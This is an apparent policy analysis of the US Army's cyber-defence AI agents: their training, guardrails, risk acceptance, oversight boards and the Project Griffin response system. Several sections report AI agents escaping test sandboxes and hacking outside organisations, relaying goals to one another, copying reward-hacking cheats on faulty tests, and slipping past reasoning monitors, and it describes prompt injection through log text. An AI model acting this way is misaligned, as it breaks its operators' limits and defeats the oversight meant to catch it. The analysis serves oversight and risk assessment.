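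Those results would help to interpret Eubank's statement, which Lawrence reported, that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". If agents had strayed five times and the command's reviewers had a 13.6% chance of catching each case, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, there would be about a 48% chance that they missed all five. The command's reviewers may be much better than that, but outsiders cannot tell how much the clean record means without a catch rate and a count of the tasks the reviewers checked.

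Useful measures of workload would also include the hours people spend reviewing for each hour an agent works, the share of results that no person opens, and the typical time spent on an approval. A high approval rate could mean that the agents are reliable or that the reviewers are tired, and the planted errors would help distinguish the two.

ARCYBER could replace the comparison between two days and six months with a test that gives the same task to agents, to human analysts and to the two working together. It would place known traces of intruders on a test network, then report how many traces each group found, how many false findings each made, and how long each took, including review and corrections. Nesburg has run a similar exercise for Aegis-4, a prototype in which four agents help to plan a cyber defence. At an event of US Cyber Command's AI task force, operators tried it alongside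 their usual manual planning. Weingartner's profile gives no results, but says that the military leaders Nesburg briefed were particularly interested in how to validate the output, sustain human oversight and measure performance in real conditions.

ARCYBER could reasonably keep secret a list of the intrusion techniques its agents miss, since that would certainly help an attacker. It might object to releasing an overall catch rate or the number of review hours for the same reason, but those figures would reveal much less.

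## Training, qualification and guardrails for agents

When people cannot check everything an agent does, they depend on how well the command trained it and on what it can do in the first place. At both of his 2026 conference appearances, Eubank described how an agent gets from training to the Army's live network. The two accounts are incomplete but consistent.

### From a work role to the live network

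Each agent starts with a work role and a job qualification record. A soldier's record is ordinarily a list of tasks to perform in front of someone already qualified, who signs off each one. Eubank has not said what an agent's record contains or who signs it. According to AFCEA, he told the August panel that every agent trains in a work role, "so there's no rogue things going on here". But a work role determines what an agent learns to do without limiting it to that work. A model that has learned to analyse computers for intrusions can usually still write software or compose an email unless something else stops it.

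The agents then train "to the same standard that humans get trained", as DefenseScoop quoted him. The methods can still differ from those used for humans. Engineers can train an agent by rewriting its instructions, giving it worked examples and better tools, or adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Since the task force needed only about 45 days to create and train agents, it probably adapted existing models instead of building its own.

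A test written for people may also be less informative about an agent. Examiners can assume that a soldier who passes on a sample of tasks will cope with similar ones, but a model may pass and then fail on a small variation that a person would find easy. If the test questions were in the model's training data, its score would also overstate its ability. But an agent can take the same practical test hundreds of times with small changes, which would be impractical with soldiers, so the command could in principle examine its agents much more thoroughly.

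After training, the agents "do operations inside of a sandbox", Eubank said in October, according to Lawrence. Trainers can plant an intruder there, so they know what the agent should find. Eubank did not give a pass mark or say how many runs an agent must complete before it moves to the live network.

A person watches the agent during its missions on the live network. If it makes a mistake, Eubank said, "they get taught the way to do it", and the agent "goes back in and re-trains itself". The second phrase probably means that people supply the correction and a training process applies it, rather than that agents alter themselves, since Lawrence's October report describes human operators doing the retraining. Neither report explains whether a retrained agent returns to the sandbox or repeats any of its qualification before the next task.

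The last step is to widen the agent's limits. "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," Eubank said. He described turning what people had learned about running, protecting and attacking networks into guardrails, then working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". A governance board reportedly decides when an agent may work unsupervised. Eubank has not said what evidence justifies a wider limit, or whether the command tightens the limits after a mistake.

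### Guardrails that block and guardrails that instruct

For the depot's server, the harness could hold the agent's command until a person approved it. Engineers can also block the action by giving the agent a read-only account, and they can use network rules to keep the agent away from machines outside its assigned area. These limits work whatever text the model produces, whereas a written instruction to ask first works only if the model follows it.

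Eubank has not specified whether the command's guardrails are restricted accounts or written rules. He spoke of a "tight framework" and said that agents are "only allowed to do so much", which could describe either. His question "how do we write those guardrails" slightly suggests written rules, though administrators also write the policies that control access. None of his reported remarks mentions an account, a permission or a network limit. The Army has been more specific about IRON, the response system planned under Project Griffin. It wants ways to stop and undo an action.

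The Army also has a tool called ARGUS that filters a model's inputs and outputs. According to Hochenberg (2026), in *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*, ARGUS runs more than 1,000 tests on a language model before deployment to check for bias, harmful content and ways around its safety guardrails. In "enforce mode" it can block malicious prompts or outputs. Such a filter does not depend on the model to follow its instructions, but it stops only what it detects. Hochenberg does not connect ARGUS with ARCYBER's agents.

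The difference matters when the command loosens a guardrail. Suppose the depot agent has worked for three months on a read-only account, which cannot disconnect servers. Its record of never disconnecting one is almost no evidence of how it would behave with an account that could. Its denied requests would be more informative. If the logs show that the agent tried to disconnect servers 40 times and the system denied each attempt, the command learns that the agent might disconnect servers once it has permission, which a record of only its completed actions would not show.

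### Comparing an agent with a human operator

Eubank said in October that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator, so they are basic". He may have meant "basic" as the military's cyber force uses it, for the first level of qualification in a work role, below senior and master.

The way new analysts are given permissions also suits agents. A new analyst gets an account that opens only the systems the job requires, and earns access to more over time. It is also sensible for both to start with read-only access. If each agent has its own account, administrators can use the network's logs to see which actions it took, and can disable it in seconds.

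Copies of one agent may be more likely than a group of soldiers to make the same mistake. Suppose ten soldiers search for an intruder who uses a new technique, and each has a 10% chance of missing the intruder. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. For ten copies of an agent with the same individual chance of failure, it could be close to 10%, because the copies may share a blind spot. The real gap is smaller, since soldiers who took the same course have overlapping blind spots too. An adversary can also rehearse against a copy of the model if anyone can download it, which is impossible with a soldier. One advantage of using copies is that a correction that works for one can reach all of them the same day.

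Retraining an agent to fix one error adjusts the model's weights and may also change its behaviour on other tasks, which is much less of a concern when correcting a soldier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks went on to cheat on unrelated ones. A qualification record therefore applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. The command would have to repeat the tests after every change, which is practical if software marks them, and keep the old version in case the new one does worse. It would have to do this often, because its operators retrain agents between tasks.

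Agents are also easier than soldiers to redirect with hostile text. Soldiers fall for forged emails, but an analyst who found a sentence in a log file saying to ignore the server would be unlikely to mistake it for an order. A model receives its orders and the log's contents as one body of text and can confuse them. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this confusion prompt injection, and ARGUS tests for them. A sentence that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others. Narrow permissions are the best protection against these attacks because a hijacked agent can do only what its account allows.

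### Agents that learn to cheat from one another

Soldiers also behave differently in a group than alone, and the command has mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested how much the presence of other agents changes an agent's behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write code that several tests would check, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

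Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke that rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

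Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, the rate of cheating again was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those whose first record had been empty. It was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labelled, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem but disappeared on the second.

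A hunt on the Army's network could go wrong in a similar way. A host analyst agent might report a computer as clean after reading half of its logs, and an automated check might accept the report because every field was filled in. Other agents that saw the accepted report might then also report computers as clean after reading only half of the logs. Vaid's results suggest that a person who catches this at the daily check-in should reject the report, remove it from the shared record, and restart the agents that read it.

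The results come only from programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may be quite different for network defence. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But two open models did copy cheats, which matters because ARCYBER was avoiding commercial frontier models in August. Qualifying agents individually would not have revealed the problem in most of the models Vaid tested, so ARCYBER would need to qualify each team of agents as a whole.

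### The break-ins of 2026

Lawrence's October report placed Eubank's remarks alongside incidents in which AI companies' agents had escaped human oversight and hacked other organisations. In the best-known incident, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and said that, for the evaluation, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks.

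OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the affair a "warning shot" and gives more detail about the oversight. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents found unknown flaws in it. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, yet the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. The agents also found ways to exchange messages and adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped because it doubted it had authority to continue, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead.

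Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

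In September Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January, that it had missed in its first review. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to the models' belief that their targets were part of a simulation, but after a closer investigation it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. Anthropic had not found signs of misconduct this serious in its audits before release.

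The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used the company's Mythos 5 model. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models, but wrote that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

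These cases are quite different from a host analyst agent reading Army logs, because the testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off many of the usual safeguards. ARCYBER's agents may also run on weaker models, which would be less able to break out. The closest parallels at the command are its agentic red team and perhaps its exploitation analyst agents.

The incidents provide evidence about both kinds of guardrail. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to make internet access impossible, but a sufficiently capable group of agents got through it. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such a test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and instructions of its public product. Because the harness and instructions changed together, the result does not show how much the instructions achieved alone. Some risk would also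 remain after a 100-fold reduction, since a model that had misbehaved in half of its runs would still misbehave in one run in 200.

AISI's mistake is most directly relevant to Eubank's plan to reduce the guardrails as the agents improve, because a more capable agent is also better at getting around those that remain. If Task Force Lexington moved its agents to a stronger model, the same limits would protect the network less, even if nobody had loosened them. AISI now holds that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

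### Whether any of the agents have strayed

Eubank said that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point", and credited the tight framework. He did not define "strayed", but in August he described what happens when agents make mistakes, so he cannot have meant that they make none. He may have meant that no agent has left the Army's network or attacked something it should not have. A stricter definition would also include an agent that used a password it came across, opened files unrelated to its task, or skipped half the logs and reported that it had searched them all.

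People disagree about such words even in the Hugging Face case. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what it was asked and cheated to do it. By that standard, a commander could truthfully report after a serious break-in that no agent had gone rogue.

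As far as has been reported, only the command's own operators check ARCYBER's agents. After their incidents, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its models' behaviour, and Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff. The Army could not share its network logs freely, but a cleared team from elsewhere in the department could do similar work. The method of checking also matters. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads its models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in from the company's own tests, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

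The record is also short. The command set up the task force in April and took about 45 days to create and train agents, so they could hardly have started work before mid-May, at most five months before Eubank spoke on 12 October. They were certainly searching the live network by 19 August, so the record covers at least 54 days. Even if the checkers missed nothing, 54 days without an agent straying could not rule out one straying every three weeks or so, because if an agent strayed at random once every 18 days on average, there would still be a 5% chance of no cases in that time.

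Discovery can take longer than that. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, about seven months later. At OpenAI, the first unauthorised message between agents dates from 12 May, and the alert that led the company to uncover the full extent of the activity came on 19 July.

Outsiders would learn more from the number and type of tasks than from the number of days. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. To have a 95% chance of producing at least one case, the command's agents would need to complete some 70,000 tasks at the first rate, but only about 35 at the second. Eubank has not said how many tasks his agents have completed.

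### The GUARD project

Another part of the Army has been paying for software meant to detect behaviour of this kind, under a project called Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD). DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI's 'unpredictable behaviors' and safeguard autonomous systems* reported that the award is worth about $6.3 million if the developers meet every milestone. Advanced Technology International manages the agreement for Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio. The award notice, dated 8 January 2026 and reproduced in GovContractFinder's *Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD) (TReX II-24-02-066)* (2026), puts the Asymmetric Warfare Division in charge. Its published description does not mention ARCYBER.

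GUARD's central idea is a "Behavior-Event Graph", a network that links the inputs a system receives to the actions it takes and the events that follow. Analysts would use it to look for unexpected behaviour before, during and after field tests, and to draw up a risk profile for each system. For example, a graph of a host analyst agent might show that the agent tends to request a more powerful account when it cannot open a log, a pattern that a reviewer who saw only one request might miss.

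It is uncertain whether GUARD would suit agents on a network. The notice refers to field tests, and DefenseScoop's summary of the planned prototype work also lists launchers and warheads, so the Army may be thinking mainly of physical weapons. The contract was due to end on 21 August 2026, according to a copy of the federal record at HigherGov (2026), a contract-tracking website. That copy dates from January and does not show whether Battelle delivered the software. If the project succeeds, the Army expects to award further contracts without opening them to other companies.

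## Who accepts risk and who approves an agent working alone

Training and guardrails reduce the chance that an AI agent does harm but don't eliminate it, so someone has to decide whether to use the agent anyway. The US military calls this decision risk acceptance. An authorizing official accepts the security risk of running a system on a military network, and a commander accepts the risk that an operation goes wrong. An ARCYBER agent that hunts for intruders probably needs both decisions, because it runs on the network and takes part in an operation.

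At the depot, the authorizing official would ask whether an intruder could hijack the host analyst agent and use its account to reach other machines. The commander would ask whether the agent might disconnect a healthy server and delay a shipment. An agent that is very hard to hijack could still be bad at deciding which servers to disconnect, so it would need both approvals.

### Authorizing officials

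Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), every system needs a valid authorization before it operates. The authorizing official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow only a test, or refuse. Only government personnel can hold the job, and they need training and expertise in the technology. They may delegate the preparatory work but not the decision, which they must record and can revoke at any time.

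The U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025) restricts the job of authorizing official to generals, members of the Senior Executive Service (the most senior career civilians) and their equivalents. The Army's chief information officer appoints them. For the Army's network as a whole, the authorizing official is the commanding general of Network Enterprise Technology Command (NETCOM), which runs the network under authority delegated by ARCYBER. If a system's owner cannot reduce a high risk, ARCYBER puts the case through its own risk assessment programme. If the risk is still high, the case goes to a council of three-star rank, which recommends a decision.

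Commanding ARCYBER therefore does not by itself give Eubank the authority to accept an agent's security risk. If NETCOM's commander had to decide, that officer would be judging a project that the head of ARCYBER had publicly praised. Being appointed by the chief information officer would give NETCOM's commander some independence, but probably not enough to make refusing comfortable.

ARCYBER has not said who authorised Task Force Lexington's agents, or whether they count as a system. Under the Department of Defense's rules, software that is part of a larger system does not need its own authorisation, but it still needs a security assessment. An agent that runs on a data platform the Army has already authorised might qualify as part of that platform, even though the official who approved the platform may never have considered software that acts on what it reads. Eubank told reporters in April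 that the Army was at a "very nascent stage of figuring out how to defend the AI we're using", according to Axios.

Significant changes send a system back through the process. Giving a read-only agent the power to disconnect servers should surely count as one. But Eubank wants to reduce the guardrails incrementally, and each change could be too small to trigger a review even if together they produce a very different agent.

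In September 2025, the Department of War announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace these rules. It criticised the old framework for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). But the 2022 instruction still seems to be in force. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, maintained by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, records no replacement up to 3 August 2026. The Pentagon chief information officer's library also lists the instruction under the department's new name, alongside a guide to adapting cybersecurity risk management for AI.

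### Commanders

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Risk Management* (2021) makes the commander the risk acceptance authority for operations. The commander sets a risk tolerance (the level of risk they are willing to accept), and subordinates make decisions within it. Anyone who cannot bring a risk within the tolerance must pass the decision up the chain of command.

Staff rate each hazard by its probability and severity, then use a matrix to convert the two ratings into a level of risk from low to extremely high. They then add controls, which would include an agent's guardrails, and rate the risk that remains. Suppose they expect the depot agent to disconnect a healthy server occasionally. Under the matrix, the risk is medium if that would degrade the depot's work, but high if it would significantly degrade the work because the depot is loading an urgent shipment.

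An agent's speed complicates the probability rating. As a rule of thumb, the manual rates a harmful event as "likely" if, without proper controls, it would happen at some point in about 1,000 exposures. A human team that disconnects two servers a week would take almost ten years to reach 1,000 exposures, while agents that disconnect 50 a day would take 20 days. A commander who accepts a human team's error rate may therefore be accepting far more errors over the same period when agents do the work, unless the permission also limits how often they can act.

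### What it means for an agent to assume risk

In August, Eubank said that the command had not turned any agents loose "to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop. An agent creates risk whenever it has an account that could damage something, but it cannot literally assume risk because it has no authority to accept it. The department reserves authorization for government personnel, and the Army gives operational risk decisions to commanders and other people. An agent could "assume" risk only in the sense that a person had accepted a class of actions in advance and the agent chose one of them without asking.

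On this reading, Eubank meant that nobody at the command had approved such a class by August. He was presumably referring only to actions that could do serious harm, since his agents were searching the network daily and a person probably didn't approve each search. He also limited the statement to "right now, today".

Commanders often give soldiers permission in advance. A soldier who meets a case that the permission technically covers but the commander clearly did not intend can stop and ask. An agent may not detect such a case, so its permission needs more exact wording.

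According to the U.S. Army manual, an effective control should specify who, what, where, when, why and how. The table applies that standard to a hypothetical permission to disconnect computers.

| | Loose permission | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Host analyst agents | One tested version of the agent, under a named officer |
| What | Isolate computers | Disconnect one laptop at a time, for up to an hour |
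| Where | The Army's network | Office laptops at three named bases |
| When | Until further notice | For 30 days, while an operator is on duty |
| Why | The agent judges that an intruder is present | A separate scanner has found a known malicious program |
| How | Any available method | One logged, reversible command, at most five times a day |

The person who signs the narrow version knows the maximum direct harm it can cause. Five disconnections a day for 30 days, each lasting up to an hour, come to at most 150 hours of lost laptop time. The loose version has no such maximum, so the person who signs it cannot really know what they have accepted. The 150-hour maximum holds only if the harness enforces the limits, and it excludes indirect effects, such as an officer being unable to send an urgent message.

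The reason for acting is the hardest part of a permission to define. If an agent may disconnect any computer it judges to be compromised, the agent decides whether each case falls within the permission and, in effect, how much risk the command takes. That comes closest to what Eubank said had not happened. If the agent first needs a match from a separate scanner, more of the decision stays with the person who wrote the permission.

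However, the narrower an agent's permissions are, the less it can help in the emergencies where the Army most wants it. A scanner that looks for known programs will miss an intruder who uses a new one, and a fast attack may reach far more than five laptops.

### The daily meeting and the governance board

Eubank has described a group that meets every day to set the agents' guardrails. Its members ask whether something is "risk that a human should be answering" or "risk that an agent can answer", he said in August. He did not say who attends, whether an authorizing official is among them, or whether the group can loosen a guardrail on its own authority. In October he said that decisions about what agents should do alone were "occurring daily and weekly inside of the headquarters". He could have meant this meeting or several others.

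According to Ceder's October article, a governance board chooses between letting an agent "continue performing a task without human intervention" and letting it work with no supervision. The only evidence for the board is that one sentence, and the article does not quote anyone about it. Lawrence's report on the same talk does not mention a board.

Those options sound almost identical. Ceder may have meant to contrast working with human intervention and working without it. Or the board may distinguish between an agent that a person watches without intervening and an agent that nobody watches. In that case, "continue" would imply that some agents already worked without intervention, which would contradict Eubank's claim that all work had a human in the loop, unless he counted watching, as he probably did. Either way, the board seems to decide which tasks an agent may do alone, but Ceder did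 not report whether it had approved any.

ARCYBER has not disclosed:

- who sits on the board
- what an agent must demonstrate before it may work alone
- whether the board keeps a record of its decisions
- whether it can withdraw a permission, and how quickly
- whether anyone outside the command checks its decisions

The board's membership matters because Task Force Lexington is so small. The people who understand the agents best probably built them, and so have an interest in their success. The Department of Defense expects authorizing officials to choose assessors with an appropriate level of independence, and the board could do the same.

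The board's criteria might be a minimum number of successful runs and a maximum error rate, or its members' general impression. A long period without incidents would be a weak reason to relax. The U.S. Army manual warns that people become complacent after such periods and neglect the controls that protect them.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend a much stricter criterion, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. They urge organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. ARCYBER would struggle to follow that advice fully, because an agent cannot hunt for threats across a military network without reading a lot of sensitive data. It could still apply the advice to agents that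 make changes.

If an agent begins to make mistakes, someone needs a record of what the board allowed, for which version of the agent and under what conditions. An operator on duty would also need the authority to suspend the permission at once, because a board that meets weekly would be too slow to stop the agent.

It is also unclear whether the board accepts risk itself or only advises someone who does. Either is possible, since one committee accepts the risk of systems that the whole department uses, while the Army's three-star council only makes recommendations. If ARCYBER's board is advisory too, some officer must make the final decision about each agent that works alone, and the command has not identified that post.

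### The April wargame

Before Task Force Lexington became public, the Army was considering how much risk to accept from agents. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 senior technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise called AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. Axios named 12 of their companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two participants asked to stay anonymous.

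The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, designed the scenario. It is set in 2027, when a confrontation in the Indo-Pacific has grown to include cyberattacks on the US military's networks. The adversary uses AI to launch repeated waves of attacks, adapting each to the Army's defences faster than people can respond.

The exercise was closer to a seminar than a game. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and then answered questions from officers and officials, Breaking Defense reported, and nobody simulated the fighting in detail. This format can bring out ideas and gaps in policy, and the U.S. Army wanted both. But it could not show how well agents would defend a network or how often they would make mistakes. The scenario assumed the attackers would outpace human defenders, so the exercise is not evidence that they would. Several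 of the companies sell automated cyber defence, which gave them a commercial reason to recommend it.

Eubank listed 19 things to work on, none of which was a product. He told reporters that the biggest was the need to "determine risk acceptance" for the use of agents. He said he had told his team they would probably have to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", but he did not explain what would vary along it. The continuum might rank actions from harmless to dangerous, or situations from peace to war, or combine the two.

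The Army planned to pilot promising new tools within 30 to 90 days, which would have meant late July at the latest. By mid-August, Task Force Lexington's agents were searching the live network, so the command may well have been using agents before it had a policy on how much risk to accept from them.

### Whether war justifies less human involvement

After the exercise, Pugh told reporters that if the Army faced a flood of cyberattacks during a conflict, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". He put this as a question more than a proposal. Waiting for a person to approve the response is more dangerous in war, because an intruder who disables a command post's network could get people killed, whereas a delayed payroll system in peacetime is an annoyance.

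A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Let p be the probability that the intruder is real, D the extra harm from waiting for a person to check if it is, and M the harm from disconnecting a healthy server. The agent should act at once when p × D > (1 − p) × M, or equivalently when p > M / (M + D). This assumes that the person who checks is always right, which favors waiting.

| | Harm from delay (D) | Harm from a mistake (M) | Agent should act alone if p is above |
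|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| War makes only delay costlier | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| War makes both equally costlier | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| War makes mistakes costlier still | 9 | 27 | 75% |

Pugh's argument holds only if war increases the harm from delay more than the harm from mistakes. That is plausible for an ordinary office laptop, but much less so for the depot's server if the depot is loading ammunition for troops in combat.

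The chance that an agent will make a mistake is harder to judge in a crisis. Units move, administrators create accounts in a hurry, and traffic surges at odd hours, all of which can look like an intrusion. An agent that is usually right in peacetime may then raise many more false alarms. Staff may also be slower to notice its mistakes, because they are already dealing with enemy attacks and could easily blame the enemy for an outage the agent caused.

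An adversary could also exploit any rule that lets the Army's agents act alone during heavy attacks. It might launch noisy attacks to trigger the rule, then plant false evidence to make the agents disconnect healthy servers. Participants in the April exercise discussed ways to lure and manipulate an adversary's agents, according to Axios, and an adversary can try the same on the Army's.

One way to limit these dangers is to decide in advance when a person must intervene. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper about protecting energy grids, recommends explicit thresholds for human intervention, limits on autonomy, and systems that people can audit. On the Army's network, for example, agents might have to stop and ask permission after disconnecting 20 computers in an hour, even in wartime.

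The strongest argument for a continuum is that the Army could write it in peacetime. According to the U.S. Army manual, intuition tends to replace deliberate planning when time is short, and too little planning time can lead to greater risk. A commander in the middle of an attack is badly placed to decide for the first time what an agent may do alone. But agents that always needed approval in peacetime would enter a war with no record of acting without it, so the Army would have to rehearse the wartime rules in exercises.

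Some of the delay may also be avoidable without removing human approval. After the exercise, Eubank distinguished human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed", according to the U.S. Army. If a request to disconnect a server has to reach a general, the answer could take hours, while an operator on duty might answer in two minutes. Delegating the approval to that operator would be fast enough for many attacks, though not for those that spread in seconds.

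ARCYBER does not appear to have published a risk continuum by early December 2026. Neither Ceder nor Lawrence mentioned one in October, and Eubank's description of daily and weekly decisions suggests that the command was still deciding case by case. It may have an internal or classified version, since knowing when the agents' rules change would help an adversary. The Army could keep those conditions secret and still publish a list of actions that require a person's approval even in war.

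## Automated defensive action under Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's effort to have AI agents both detect and respond to attacks on its network. Its solicitation, which invited companies to propose a product, is the most detailed public statement of the controls the Army wants on agents, including a "master kill switch" and an "undo" function. The Army does not appear to have published test results for any product meant to meet these requirements.

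A mistake does more harm when software acts on it. A false alarm about the depot's server takes up some of an analyst's time if the system only detects threats, but the depot loses the server if the system also responds to them. Garrett describes how a soldier using NimbusAI, the alerting tool that ARCYBER already uses, still chooses how to intercept a threat. Griffin would let software make part of that choice.

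### From the wargame to two companies

The project came out of the Army's April wargame with technology executives, which produced a list of 17 to 20 capabilities worth pursuing. Army leaders then started a programme called Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems (ARDS), which some reports call ARDCS or ARDIS. Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* (2026) lists Griffin as one of the programme's first three lines of effort. Another would use agents to deceive attackers, and the third would use agents to check the security of the Army's network and its suppliers. Pugh wants monthly updates on each, attended by the people who can remove obstacles. He also wants dedicated money for AI, because ARCYBER cannot pay for the work from its operating budget alone.

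The Army published the Griffin solicitation on 20 August 2026 and gave companies a week to reply. A week is hardly long enough to design a product, so the deadline favors existing ones, which fits Pugh's stated preference for tools that industry already has. The short deadline also makes it more likely that suppliers will have to add some of the controls to products designed without them.

The Army received more than 100 submissions and cut them to ten, then two, according to Lawrence. In late October it named the two companies, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, Harper reported. World Wide Technology is working with a firm called Crogl to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. Harper's article does not describe Amazon's role or how the companies will split the money.

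The Army's project manager for cyber warfare is in charge of the pilot, and ARCYBER's Task Force Secure will run the resulting system. Eubank said in October that a lieutenant colonel leads Task Force Secure. In his reported remarks, he did not give the task force's size or say whether its agents will work under the same guardrails as Task Force Lexington's.

### How IRON would handle an alert

The Army wants a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reprints the official summary, which calls IRON a "context filter" for automating defensive action on the Army's part of the department's network.

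At the depot, the process would begin with alerts from existing security tools. One tool might report that the server had started an unfamiliar program at three in the morning, and another that the server had contacted an unfamiliar address abroad.

IRON would then analyse the context to separate real threats from false positives. It might check whether an administrator had scheduled an update for that night, or whether the address belonged to a supplier. The summary does not specify which sources IRON must consult. A system with data only on programs and addresses could correctly identify an intruder without detecting that the depot is loading an urgent shipment.

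Cost may limit how much context IRON reads. Wayne Sok, the product manager for the Army's defensive cyber warfare tools, warned companies against pilots that look good and then run up large token bills. A language model that read 2,000 tokens about each of a million alerts a day would process two billion tokens. Engineers could avoid most of that by having ordinary software discard the less suspicious alerts first, but the model would then miss any intrusion among them.

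Next, IRON would compare its confidence with thresholds that administrators had set. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that these thresholds determine the level of response. At a high enough level, IRON might choose to isolate the server.

Finally, it would send a command to a "policy enforcement point", an existing security tool that can carry out the decision. The solicitation's examples are Tychon, which manages laptops and other endpoints, and Microsoft Defender, an antivirus tool. The commands cover seven functions for now, including temporary firewall blocks and vulnerability patching.

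This short list of commands could be a strong safeguard. If the security tools accept only those seven kinds of command from IRON's account, the agent cannot carry out any other kind, whatever its model produces. But one kind of command may apply to a very large number of machines, so an agent that can only isolate computers could still do enormous damage by isolating all of them.

### False alarms when real intrusions are rare

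Even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the time when it acts, because harmless events far outnumber intrusions. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 10 of them are intrusions, and IRON catches 90% of those. The table uses these invented numbers and assumes that IRON responds to every event it identifies as an intrusion.

| False-alarm rate | Right responses a day | Wrong responses a day | Share that are right |
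|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 9 | About 1 | 90% |

In the first row, IRON classifies 99.9% of harmless events correctly, but more than 99% of its responses are against healthy machines or legitimate traffic. Catching all 10 intrusions would add one correct response a day and prevent none of the wrong ones.

More generally, let p be the share of events that are real intrusions, c the share of intrusions that IRON catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of correct responses is then pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). If p is one in 100,000, f must fall to roughly one in 100,000 before correct responses are as common as wrong ones.

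If a company demonstrated the first system in a test where half the events were attacks, 99.9% of its responses would be right. The same software would perform very badly on the live network, where attacks are much rarer. Anyone judging a Griffin prototype therefore needs its false-alarm rate on ordinary Army traffic, measured over enough events to detect an error that occurs once in 100,000.

A million events a day is a plausible figure for the Army. Maj. Gen. Jacqueline McPhail, who commands NETCOM, said that its systems face 1.2 million cyberattacks a day, according to AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future*. Many of these are probably automated probes that fail immediately, not intrusions. Harmless events would add to the total.

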